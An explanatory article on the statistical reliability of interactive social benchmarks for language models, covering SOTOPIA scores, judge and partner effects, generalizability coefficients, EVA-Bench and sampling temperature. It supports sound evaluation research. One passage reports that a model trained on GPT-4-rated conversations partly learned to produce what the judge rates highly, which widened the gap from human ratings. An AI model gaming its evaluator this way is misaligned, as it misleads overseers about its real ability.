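# Variance, reproducibility and statistical reliability of interactive social benchmark rankings

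## How an interactive social benchmark turns conversations into a ranking

An interactive social benchmark scores a language model on whole conversations or games with a partner, such as haggling over a used car, rebooking a customer's flight or bluffing in a card game. The partner can be another model, a person or a program. Researchers run many of these conversations, score each one and rank the models by their average scores. A model's average depends on its own ability, but also on the partner, the scorer, the situations that came up and luck.

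The scores of one model, Sotopia-RL, show how large these influences can be. In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with rewards to pursue goals in conversation. They tested it on SOTOPIA-Hard, the difficult part of a benchmark of role-played social situations. The main score, goal completion, rates from 0 to 10 how far the model got what its character wanted. Sotopia-RL averaged 7.17 when OpenAI's GPT-4o was both its partner and the judge, the model that scores the finished conversation, and 7.81 with a different partner and the same judge. The public download page for the trained weights, or checkpoint, ulab-ai's *sotopia-rl-qwen-2.5-7B-grpo*, lists the 7.17 without naming a partner or a judge.

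In September 2026, Gong, Xu and colleagues introduced another training method, TACT, in *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents*. They also ran the published Sotopia-RL checkpoint for comparison, and it scored 3.00.

| | Yu and colleagues, main result | Yu and colleagues, other partner | Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion (0 to 10) | 7.17 | 7.81 | 3.00 |
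| Partner | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B trained to imitate GPT-4o | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Judge | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
| Scenarios | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Character pairings per scenario | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The partner, the judge and the number of pairings all differ between the first and last columns. There are also smaller differences, such as that Gong and colleagues had their own procedure for rescuing conversations in which a model produced unusable output. We therefore can't tell how much of the 4.17-point gap comes from any one setting. Yu and colleagues changed one setting at a time, which gives a rough idea of the size of each effect. Their model scored between 6.38 and 7.75 across five partners, and between 7.35 and 8.25 across five judges. Both ranges are well above 3.00, but neither includes the partner or the judge that Gong and colleagues used.

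Sotopia-RL's rank also changed. It came first in the main table of Yu and colleagues, above GPT-4o, which scored 6.97, but last of eight on SOTOPIA-Hard in the table of Gong and colleagues, below a 4-billion-parameter model with no social training. The two tables have no other model in common, so this is not strictly a reversal of order, but they give very different impressions of Sotopia-RL.

### From a scenario to a score

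Following one score through *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) shows where the partner, the judge and chance can affect it. The benchmark started from 90 scenarios. GPT-4 drafted them, with examples from older datasets as inspiration, and the researchers checked each by hand and threw out a tenth. A scenario has a context that both parties see and a private goal for each party. In one, a seller is asking $100 for an antique chair on a patio. The buyer's goal is to pay $80 and the seller's is to get $90, so at most one of them can succeed completely.

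Zhou and colleagues wrote 40 characters, each with an occupation, a personality, values and a secret. They drew five suitable pairs for every scenario, such as relatives for a family dinner, so the 90 scenarios make 450 tasks. The relationship between the two characters determines what each can see of the other. Friends, relatives and couples see everything except secrets, while strangers see nothing. Two tasks with the same scenario can therefore call for different tactics. For example, an appeal to good manners may work on a partner who values conformity but fail with one who responds to feelings.

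Then two models play the characters. On its turn, a model can speak, make a gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave. The conversation ends when one side leaves or after 20 turns. Zhou and colleagues chose this limit because people normally finish most of the tasks within it. An *episode* is one conversation or game, from the first turn to the final score.

A judge, originally GPT-4, then reads the episode and scores each character on seven dimensions. The last four columns below show Zhou and colleagues' averages for the four models they compared.

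| Dimension | Range | What the judge assesses | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-70b | MPT-30b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | Did the character achieve its goal? | 7.62 | 6.45 | 5.38 | 4.10 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Was the behaviour natural and in character? | 9.28 | 9.15 | 8.10 | 6.17 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Did the character learn anything new and important? | 3.73 | 3.40 | 3.11 | 2.11 |
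| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Did the relationship improve or suffer? | 1.94 | 1.23 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Did the character gain or lose materially? | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Did the character give away what it wanted to hide? | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Did the character break norms or laws? | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.09 |

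Each number is an average over tasks and partners, since Zhou and colleagues paired the models in every combination. They found that a weak partner lowers the score of the model talking to it. Many papers add an overall score, the simple mean of the seven dimensions. GPT-4's seven entries sum to 23.17, for a mean of 3.31. This is better than it looks, because a perfect character would get only 40 points in total, or 5.71 on average.

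All seven scales are ten points wide, but they contribute unequally to the overall ranking because models hardly differ on some of them. The four models are within 0.07 points on secrets and 0.04 on social rules, but 3.52 apart on goal completion. About two thirds of the overall gap between GPT-4 and MPT-30b comes from goal completion and believability. Most later work reports goal completion first, partly because the scores GPT-4 assigned followed human ratings most closely on that dimension.

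The last step is to sort the models by score. Here the order is GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama-2, MPT on five of the seven dimensions, but MPT comes first on secrets. The ranking also depends on which models are included. Yu and colleagues mention a rival method, AMPO, that scored 7.50 on SOTOPIA-Hard, higher than their own headline figure. They left it out of the main comparison because it writes out long reasoning before each utterance, which they considered unfair. Excluding it is defensible, but their claim to first place depends on that choice.

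### What "hard" has meant

The name SOTOPIA-Hard has also changed meaning. Zhou and colleagues used it for 20 *tasks*, each a scenario with a particular pair of characters. For every task they estimated the best score any model might reach (the average plus three standard deviations, a measure of spread) and the worst GPT-4 might get (its average minus three standard deviations), keeping both within the scale. The 20 tasks with the widest gap between the two became the hard set. Because spread enters the formula twice, a task can qualify through erratic scores as well as low ones. A set chosen this way is likely to be noisier than the rest of the benchmark.

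A year later Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SOTOPIA-π*, tested on 14 hard tasks out of the 90 and credited that selection to the original paper. Later papers kept the number 14 as a count of scenarios but derived different totals from it. Yu and colleagues used ten pairings per scenario, for 140 combinations, and Gong and colleagues used five, for 70. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) describes the hard set as 70 tasks out of 450. *SAVOIR* (2026) has 14 scenarios, and *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) has 28 "scene–role objectives", which matches 14 scenarios with each of the two roles counted separately.

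Most of these counts describe the same 14 scenarios in different units, but the step from 20 tasks to 14 scenarios is not just a change of units. The 20 tasks may have come from 14 distinct scenarios, which would explain the number. But using every pairing in those scenarios would add dozens of tasks that the original procedure never identified as hard. That procedure also measured difficulty for the 2023 version of GPT-4, which is quite different from the models now being tested.

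### Benchmarks without a judge

SOTOPIA needs a judge because a chat about an antique chair has no clear result that shows who did well. Other designs use situations with a *verified outcome*, one that a program can check, such as a game of Werewolf, where the rules determine who won. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) collects 22 social games of this kind, from the prisoner's dilemma to games with hidden traitors. This removes the judge as a source of variation, but the partner and luck remain, and luck may matter more when a single vote decides a game.

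In service benchmarks, the tested model acts as a customer service agent. It helps a *simulated user*, a second language model that plays the customer from written instructions. At the end, a program can check whether the booking or refund is correct, as in tau-bench. But if the simulated user fails to follow its instructions or gives a wrong date, the tested model may lose the point.

Cooperative games take this further, because the players succeed or fail together. He and colleagues include a four-player version of the stag hunt, a standard example in game theory. The hunters win the big prize only if enough of them go after the stag, so a player who doubts the others does better to settle for a hare. A low score can mean that the tested model failed to cooperate, or that it cooperated with players who did not. Readers cannot tell which from the score alone, so the choice of teammates affects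 what the benchmark measures.

### The average and its uncertainty

Whatever the design, the benchmark's final result is an average over a limited number of episodes, and another batch would have given a slightly different average. A few basic quantities describe how much the average varies between batches. Suppose a model plays five independent episodes and gets goal scores of 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10.

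The *mean* is their sum divided by their number: 35 / 5 = 7.

The *variance* measures how widely the scores scatter around the mean. The distances from the mean of 7 are −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3. Their squares add up to 20, and dividing by one less than the number of scores gives a variance of 20 / 4 = 5. Dividing by four instead of five corrects for having estimated the mean from the same scores. The square root of the variance, here about 2.24, is the *standard deviation*, which is in the same units as the scores.

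The *standard error* is the typical distance between an average and the value that unlimited data would give. Dividing the variance by the number of scores and taking the square root gives √(5 / 5) = 1. The average of five episodes is therefore typically about 1 point from the value it estimates, compared with about 2.24 points between a single episode's score and the mean.

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range built from the standard error. With five scores, the interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side of the mean, from 4.2 to 9.8. The multiplier comes from the t-distribution and falls towards 1.96 as the number of scores grows. If researchers repeated the exercise many times and built an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. An interval this wide is close to useless on a ten-point scale, so five episodes are too few to estimate the true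 value well.

Doubling the number of episodes removes less than a third of the standard error. With the same variance, the mean score over 70 independent episodes would have a standard error of √(5 / 70) = 0.27, and over 140 it would be 0.19. Real benchmarks have larger errors than this because episodes that share a scenario tend to go well or badly together, so the tenth episode in the chair scenario adds less information than the first.

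The "true value" in these definitions is the average that endless episodes would give under the same settings, not an underlying social skill. Sotopia-RL has one true value with GPT-4o as partner and judge, and another with Qwen3.5-4B and DeepSeek-v4-pro, so 7.17 and 3.00 could both be excellent estimates of different quantities. Gong and colleagues built the interval around their figure, 2.14 to 4.07, by redrawing scenarios, so it doesn't account for a change of judge. The 7.17 score can therefore fall far outside it without either team having made a mistake.

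### Repeating, reproducing and measuring the right thing

Two different checks tend to go by the same name. One is to *repeat* a result with the same materials: the same checkpoint, scenarios, partner, judge and prompts. The other is to *reproduce* it with new ones, to find out whether the conclusion holds beyond the original set-up. (Fields differ in which word they use for which.)

In the appendix to the Sotopia-RL paper, the 7.17 reappears as 7.39 and the 7.81 as 7.75 under the same named partner and judge, presumably from second runs. These shifts of 0.22 and 0.06 are small compared with the gap between the two papers, but not compared with the differences that decide a ranking. In the main table, Sotopia-RL leads GPT-4o by 0.20, which Yu and colleagues report as statistically significant.

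The 3.00 is not a failed replication, since hardly any of the materials were the same, and it isn't much evidence about whether the training works. A better test would compare Sotopia-RL, under new conditions, with the simpler method it is meant to improve on. In the original paper that method is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to imitate GPT-4o's conversations, and Sotopia-RL beats it by 7.81 to 6.76. In *SocialRL*, a third group, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), ran both kinds of model on different scenarios with four other partners. Their Sotopia-RL baseline averaged 48.6% goal achievement and their behaviour-cloning baseline 47.4%, though behaviour cloning was slightly ahead against one partner, Qwen3.5-35B. Sotopia-RL still led on average, but its lead shrank from about 10% of the scale to about 1%. Some of that change may come from differences in how the two teams built their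 baselines.

A benchmark score is *reliable* if repeating the measurement gives nearly the same answer, and *valid* if it reflects what it is supposed to measure, in this case how well a model deals with people. A score can be reliable without being valid. SOTOPIA-π describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly. On the hard tasks, GPT-4 as judge gave the trained model 5.71 for goal completion and gave GPT-4 as a player 5.89, while human raters gave them 4.29 and 5.25. More runs with the same judge would have made the 5.71 more precise but brought it no closer to the human score of 4.29. SOTOPIA-π also reports that the gap between GPT-4's ratings and human ratings widened during training, as one would expect if the model was partly learning to produce what GPT-4 rates highly.

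Sotopia-RL shows a milder version of this. Human raters gave it 5.89, where GPT-4o had given it 7.81. The three models compared stayed in the same order, but the lead over the runner-up shrank from 0.60 to 0.09. Adding more judges does not necessarily help, because models can make the same errors. Gong and colleagues had three judge models from different companies score the same conversations, and all three ranked TACT first on goal completion. They add that this does not establish agreement with human assessments. Games scored by rules avoid this problem because the rules determine the winner, but it is still unclear how well winning at Werewolf predicts a model's ability to settle a quarrel between flatmates.

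## Separating the sources of variation in a score

Yu and colleagues tried five judges on Sotopia-RL, but a test of one model can't show whether the choice of judge affects a ranking. The order can change only if switching judges shifts some models' scores more than others, so a new judge that scores every model half a point lower would leave it the same.

Researchers can tell these cases apart using generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological tests. They split each score into parts, estimate how much each part varies, and use these estimates to work out how well a ranking would hold up under new conditions.

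### One score as a sum

For an interactive benchmark, the score of one episode can be written like this:

score = overall mean + model + scenario + partner + judge + wording + (model × scenario) + (model × partner) + (model × judge) + (model × wording) + run noise

The × marks an *interaction*, an effect that differs between tested models. The last column below uses invented numbers to build up a score of 7.

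| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | Average over all models and conditions | 6.0 |
| Model | How far this model is above or below the average | +0.4 |
| Scenario | How easy the scenario is for all models | −1.1 |
| Partner | How much the partner helps or hinders all models | +0.3 |
| Judge | How generous the judge is to all models | −0.5 |
| Wording | How much the prompt's wording helps all models | +0.1 |
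| Model × scenario | How well the scenario suits this model in particular | +0.6 |
| Model × partner | How well the partner suits this model in particular | −0.2 |
| Model × judge | How much the judge favours this model in particular | +0.1 |
| Model × wording | How well the wording suits this model in particular | 0.0 |
| Run noise | What would differ if the episode ran again with the same settings | +1.3 |
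| Score | | 7.0 |

Researchers estimate these parts by putting several models through the same conditions and comparing the averages, because a single score doesn't show them separately. The variance of each part across many models or conditions is its *variance component*.

Now suppose that judge 1 gives model A an average of 7.0 and model B an average of 6.5. Two other judges score the same episodes (again with invented numbers):

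| | Judge 1 | Judge 2: a point harsher on both | Judge 3: a point harsher on A only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Model B | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| A minus B | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Relative to judge 1, judge 2 has a judge effect of −1 and no interaction. Judge 3 has a judge effect of −0.5, the average of its two deductions, and an interaction of −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B. Judge 3 is more lenient than judge 2 on average, but only judge 3 reverses the order of A and B.

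If models A and B face the same conditions, the overall mean and the effects of scenario, partner, judge and wording are identical in both scores, so subtracting one score from the other cancels them. The interactions between model and condition don't cancel, and neither does the run noise. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies the same subtraction to AI agents. The condition it studies is the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. A scaffold can change the order of the models only if it helps some more than others.

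All this holds only if the models are tested under the same conditions. The gap between Sotopia-RL's 7.17 and 3.00, for example, still includes any overall difference in how high the judges score. Leaderboards that copy their scores from several papers have the same problem.

*Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) measured how large these shifts can be when language models do the scoring. Seven models rated executives' answers in 1,946 earnings calls on thirteen measures, such as sentiment and clarity. The transcripts correspond to the tested models in a benchmark, and the seven models are the judges. On average, 34.4% of the variance came from differences between transcripts that the judges agreed on, and 33.4% came from some judges scoring consistently higher than others. The remaining 32.2% came from disagreement about particular transcripts, together with any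 run noise. Only this last part can reorder the transcripts. By a conventional threshold, averaging the seven judges' scores produced reliable rankings for ten of the thirteen measures but reliable score levels for only five.

### Fixed and sampled conditions

Whether an interaction counts as an error depends on the claim. A condition is *fixed* if the claim covers only the versions the researchers used, as in "A beats B when GPT-4o is the judge". If GPT-4o favours A, that preference is part of what the claim describes.

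A condition is *sampled* if the versions used stand in for many others that would have served as well. Statisticians call such a condition random. When the judge is sampled, the claim is closer to "A beats B according to any competent judge", and GPT-4o's particular bias toward A counts as error because another judge might not share it. A condition can count as sampled even if the sample consists of a single judge.

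The data can't determine which kind of claim to make. Scenarios are nearly always treated as sampled, since few people care about one particular scenario, such as the antique chair. Judges are more debatable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as sampled but the judge as fixed, because researchers usually choose a judge deliberately. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) allows either, as long as the researcher states which claim is being made. The usual language of social benchmarks suggests treating partners as sampled. A claim that a model has social intelligence presumably covers more than skill at talking to GPT-4o, even if GPT-4o was the only partner in the experiment.

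### The generalizability coefficient

The *generalizability coefficient* for rankings is the share of the variance in the models' averages that reflects lasting differences between the models. It ranges from 0 to 1. With V for a variance and n for the number of scenarios, partners, judges, wordings or episodes per model, it is:

coefficient = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × scenario) / n(scenarios) + V(model × partner) / n(partners) + V(model × judge) / n(judges) + V(model × wording) / n(wordings) + V(run noise) / n(episodes)]

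Each interaction term shrinks only when researchers sample more of its own condition. For example, adding scenarios reduces the model × scenario term but not the model × judge term. The formula omits the main effects of scenario, partner, judge and wording because they cancel when models are compared. A coefficient for score levels, which matters when a model has to pass a fixed mark, would include them.

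Hardy and colleagues note that the coefficient equals the squared correlation between the measured averages and the averages the models would have over all possible conditions. If both sets of averages follow a normal distribution, the chance that two models picked at random come out in the right order is ½ + arcsin(√coefficient) / π. This chance is 50% for a coefficient of 0 and 100% for a coefficient of 1.

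The next example uses invented variances: 0.25 for the model, 1.0 for its interaction with the scenario, 0.10 with the partner, 0.05 with the judge, 0.05 with the wording, and 4 for run noise. Suppose that researchers can choose between three designs:

- **Small:** 14 scenarios with 5 episodes each, and one partner, judge and wording
- **Large:** 90 scenarios with 5 episodes each, and one partner, judge and wording
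- **Varied:** 70 scenarios with one episode each, spread evenly over 5 partners, 2 judges and 2 wordings

| | Small | Large | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes per model | 70 | 450 | 70 |
| Model variance | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Error from scenarios | 1.0 / 14 = 0.071 | 1.0 / 90 = 0.011 | 1.0 / 70 = 0.014 |
| Error from partners | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.10 / 5 = 0.020 |
| Error from judges | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 |
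| Error from wordings | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 |
| Error from run noise | 4 / 70 = 0.057 | 4 / 450 = 0.009 | 4 / 70 = 0.057 |
| Total error | 0.329 | 0.220 | 0.141 |
| Coefficient | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Chance of the right order for two random models | 73% | 76% | 79% |

The large design has more than six times as many episodes as the small one, but its coefficient is only 0.10 higher. It nearly eliminates the errors from scenarios and run noise, but the single partner, judge and wording still contribute 0.20 to the error variance. Even with unlimited scenarios and episodes, the coefficient could not exceed 0.25 / 0.45 = 0.56. The varied design exceeds that limit with 70 episodes.

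Hardy and colleagues estimated this kind of ceiling for nine agent benchmarks, including the airline part of tau-bench, using data from 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Unlimited extra tasks would raise the coefficient for ranking models by at most 0.097 on any of the nine. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, the coefficient would rise from 0.148 to 0.153, because the remaining error comes from different models suiting different scaffolds. *AI Cartography* (2026) applies the same reasoning to rankings that average several benchmarks, where a model's particular strength on one benchmark counts as error.

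Fixing a condition raises the coefficient without any new data. If the partner, judge and wording in the example are all fixed, their interactions count as signal instead of error, which raises the signal to 0.45. The coefficient then rises from 0.43 to 0.78 for the small design and from 0.53 to 0.96 for the large one. Both pairs of values are correct, but the higher ones apply only to this partner, judge and wording. The effect is smaller in Kishore's example with simulated ratings, where averaging three judge models over four prompt wordings yields 0.93 if the judges are a sample and 0.98 if they are fixed.

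Hardy and colleagues found much larger differences in real data. Across the nine benchmarks, the coefficients ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. The lower coefficients apply when a reader treats the ranking of systems as a ranking of models.

The coefficient also depends on which models are compared. The four models in the original SOTOPIA table have a variance of about 2.26 on goal completion. Using that variance instead of 0.25 would raise the small design's coefficient to 0.87. With closely matched models that had a variance of 0.05, the coefficient would fall to 0.13. The same benchmark can therefore reliably separate strong models from weak ones but be nearly useless for ranking the top five.

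### What EVA-Bench measured

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of decomposition to voice agents, which handle customer or employee requests over the phone. A simulated user calls the agent with a goal, such as rebooking a flight, and the two talk in audio. The benchmark has 213 scenarios: 50 in airline service, 80 in IT support and 83 in human resources.

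The decomposition used 4 of the 12 evaluated systems, with five episodes, or trials, of every scenario for each system. Where a metric needed a judge, the same judge model scored each episode three times. For each metric and system, a separate mixed-effects model, which is a regression that estimates several layers of variation at once, split the variance into differences between scenarios, between trials of the same scenario, and between repeated scores of the same episode. The table gives each source's lowest and highest share of the variance among the systems.

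| Metric | Scenario | Trial | Repeated judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 33.2–47.3% | 52.7–66.8% | no judge |
| Authentication success | 12.1–30.3% | 69.7–87.9% | no judge |
| Conversation completion | 0.0–14.9% | 85.1–100.0% | no judge |
| Turn-taking | 7.1–21.6% | 78.4–92.9% | no judge |
| Faithfulness to policy and facts | 20.9–41.9% | 40.4–65.1% | 14.0–20.6% |
| Conversation progression | 4.0–20.9% | 54.4–59.1% | 23.2–36.8% |
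| Conciseness | 7.8–26.4% | 42.0–56.7% | 30.4–37.5% |
| Speech fidelity | 0.0–21.1% | 69.4–80.4% | 9.5–28.4% |
| Transcription of key details (two systems) | 19.7–26.1% | 68.4–72.0% | 5.5–8.2% |

Trial variance exceeded scenario variance on all nine metrics overall, and for every individual system except GPT-Realtime-1.5 on faithfulness, where scenarios accounted for 41.9% of the variance and trials for 40.4%. Two attempts at the same call therefore usually differed more than the average results of two different calls.

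Bogavelli and colleagues attribute the trial variance to the agents' own unpredictability, but some of it probably comes from the simulated caller, which can phrase a request differently each time. Although automatic checks for caller errors led to reruns of 12.0% of trials, they would not remove ordinary variation in how the caller speaks. The share for judging measures only how consistently one judge scores the same episode, not how much a different judge would disagree. In Messing's safety benchmark, which used three judges, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%.

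These fits treat each system separately, so they can't show whether scenarios favour some systems over others. Bogavelli and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis with all four systems together. The interaction between system and scenario was statistically significant in all 22 combinations of metric and domain that they examined. It accounted for 4% to 18% of the variance, with a median of 11%.

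For task completion in the airline domain, the system accounted for 3.3% of the variance, its interaction with the scenario for 11.5% and trial noise for 57.9%. The ratio is roughly 1 to 3.5 to 17.5, close to the 1 to 4 to 16 of the invented example. With these shares and 50 scenarios, the formula gives a coefficient of about 0.88 for five trials per scenario and about 0.70 for one. In IT support, where the systems differed more (20.5% of the variance), the coefficient with five trials is about 0.99. Noisy episodes can therefore still produce a dependable ranking if there are enough of them and the systems differ enough. But EVA-Bench has only one simulated user, so these coefficients treat the caller as fixed, and its data cannot be used to estimate how the ranking would change with another caller.

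### Where the assumptions fail

The sum assumes that effects add up in the same way for every model, which cannot be true near the ends of a scale. A judge who takes two points off every score turns a 9 into a 7 but can only turn a 1 into a 0. The weaker model loses less, so the judge's general harshness narrows the gap between the models and looks like an interaction between judge and model.

When a score records only success or failure, run noise depends on the model's success rate, although the formula uses one value for all models. The variance of such a score is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it falls from 0.25 at a rate of 50% to 0.0475 at 95%. In EVA-Bench, the total variance of conversation completion was 0.2025 for one system and 0.0139 for another, probably because the second completed nearly every call.

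Hardy and colleagues keep predicted success rates between 0% and 100% by adding effects on the *log-odds* scale, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A gain of one unit raises a success rate of 50% to 73%, but a rate of 95% only to 98%. The drawback is that their coefficients describe changes in log-odds and match the percentages on a leaderboard only approximately.

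The sum also leaves out effects that depend on a combination of three or more conditions. For example, a model might do badly only when a stubborn partner is paired with a judge who dislikes concessions. If each combination is run only once, nobody can distinguish such an effect from run noise. Repeating the episode with the same partner and judge would make the average look more precise without removing the effect. Messing's decomposition omits the interaction between the tested model and the judge, so it can show that an average score is uncertain, but not whether a new judge would reorder the models.

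In practice, most studies have too few judges or partners to estimate a variance. With only one judge, the model × judge interaction is inseparable from the model's own effect, so a judge's favouritism is counted as the model's ability. Two or three judges help only a little. In Kishore's simulation, the estimated variance in generosity between three judges was 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Interactions are easier to estimate when there are many things to score, and Kishore had 120 texts. A benchmark with eight models and two judges has only (8 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 7 independent comparisons for estimating the interaction. Even without run noise, the 95% confidence interval would extend from less than half the estimate to more than four times it.

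Finally, the formula treats the judges as independent draws from a larger population. Judges that share the same errors are not independent, and a bias they all share raises the coefficient. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into all three simulated judges. The analysis counted this preference as a real difference between the texts, which raised the variance attributed to such differences to 1.089, compared with 0.871 for the simulated human raters.

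## Sampling temperature and differences between identical runs

Two episodes can share every setting and still end differently. Most of this run noise starts with the way a language model produces text. The model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or a piece of a word. For each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The *temperature*, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores:

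probability of token i = exp(score of i / T) / [sum of exp(score of j / T) over all tokens j]

Suppose that a model plays the buyer in SOTOPIA's antique chair scenario and has just written "Would you take". To keep the example small, only three words can come next, with invented scores:

| Next word | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| seventy | 2.0 | 50% | 91% |
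| eighty | 1.5 | 30% | 8% |
| ninety | 1.1 | 20% | 1% |

Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.2 makes the gaps between them five times as large, so the token with the highest score gets nearly all the probability. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software just picks the token with the highest score.

The buyer wants to pay $80 and the seller wants $90. If the buyer opens with $70, the seller may ask for $90 and the two may settle on $80, which meets the buyer's goal. If the buyer opens with $90, the seller already has its price and can accept at once, so the buyer fails within two turns. Smaller differences also affect later turns, because the model computes its next scores from the whole conversation so far. A different opening brings a different reply, and both change the probabilities of everything that follows.

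In this example, temperature affects the buyer's average score as well as the spread. The bad offer comes up in one episode in five at temperature 1 and one in a hundred at 0.2. If "ninety" were the most likely choice instead, a lower temperature would reduce the buyer's average score.

### When temperature changes the order

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured both effects on coding agents. They combined three models with two scaffolds and gave each combination the 500 software repairs of a benchmark called SWE-Bench-Verified. Each attempted the full set ten times at the temperature that the model's developers suggest, and ten times at temperature 0. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. With the scaffold R2E-Gym, the average share of solved tasks was:

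| Model | Suggested temperature | Solved at suggested temperature | Solved at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 23.9% | 22.3% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 34.9% | 35.4% |

DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding. The extra training seems to raise the score by 10.5 points at the suggested temperatures but lower it by 3.1 points at temperature 0. The effect of temperature therefore depends on the model and can change the order of a ranking. The order didn't reverse with the other scaffold, where DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4% but stayed ahead of Qwen3-32B's 16.4%. Negotiation may respond to temperature quite differently from coding.

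### Temperature 1 for the players, 0 for the judge

In SOTOPIA, Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to 1 for the models that played the characters, to encourage diverse responses, and to 0 for the judge, to keep its scores stable.

Running players at temperature 1 samples more of the conversations that a model could have, but it also makes single episodes noisier, so the average needs more of them. A shared temperature also suits some models better than others, since the developers of DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2 suggest very different values. In SocialGym, He and colleagues instead left every model at its default settings. This tests models as people normally use them, but part of the difference between two models may then come from their settings. Some reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, don't have a temperature setting.

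Running a judge at temperature 0 hides its uncertainty. Suppose that at temperature 1 a judge gives an episode a 7 with probability 55% and a 4 with probability 45%. Many draws would average 5.65, but at temperature 0 the judge returns 7 every time. The repeated 7s look reliable, but a small change to the prompt might turn them all into 4s.

### Why temperature 0 still varies

Even without a random draw, the same request often produces different text in different runs. This happens because a language model performs an enormous number of additions for every token, and computers round numbers, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, on a computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

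*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that identical runs differ mainly because batch sizes vary. A server groups requests from many users into batches, and the software arranges the additions differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a benchmark score can depend on how many other people were using the model at the time. When a language model processes exactly the same batch twice, the results normally agree to the last digit. The paper argues that a more popular explanation, that the many processors on a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, is not the main cause.

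The rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change which token has the highest score. But if "seventy" and "eighty" are almost tied, rounding can swap their order, and the conversation then continues differently. Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, according to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*. The outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged.

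Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, doesn't eliminate differences between identical runs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the draws but not the rounding. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that rounding also shifts the probabilities at ordinary temperatures, so the same random number can select a different token.

Researchers who run a model on their own hardware can reduce or eliminate these differences. Storing numbers with more digits reduces them but does not rule them out, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes two methods that can make outputs identical but make generation somewhat slower. One keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size. The other checks tokens after generating them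 and redoes those that fail. Identical outputs make a score easier to repeat but no more accurate, because the benchmark then replays just one of the many conversations the model could have had, and that one may be unusually good or bad.

Companies that host models can also change them without notice. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, fixed the model names and agent versions in their experiments, but the hosting services chose which build of each model to run, and the experiment has no record of the choice. They note that builds, server load and routing can change at any time. Unlike rounding, a new build can push all later scores in the same direction, which more runs won't average out. If one model ran before the change and its rival after it, the difference between their scores includes the whole shift.

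Bjarnason and colleagues found no sign that temperature 0 made benchmark scores steadier. Across their six combinations of model and scaffold, the standard deviation between runs was never lower at temperature 0 than at the suggested temperature. For Qwen3-32B with the simpler scaffold, it rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Ten runs are too few to show that such a rise is real, and some of the variation may come from the tools and their timing. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that variation under supposedly deterministic settings can change model rankings (Atil and colleagues, 2025) and that judges can change their verdicts at temperature 0 (Tamba, 2026).

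### Erratic episodes, steady averages

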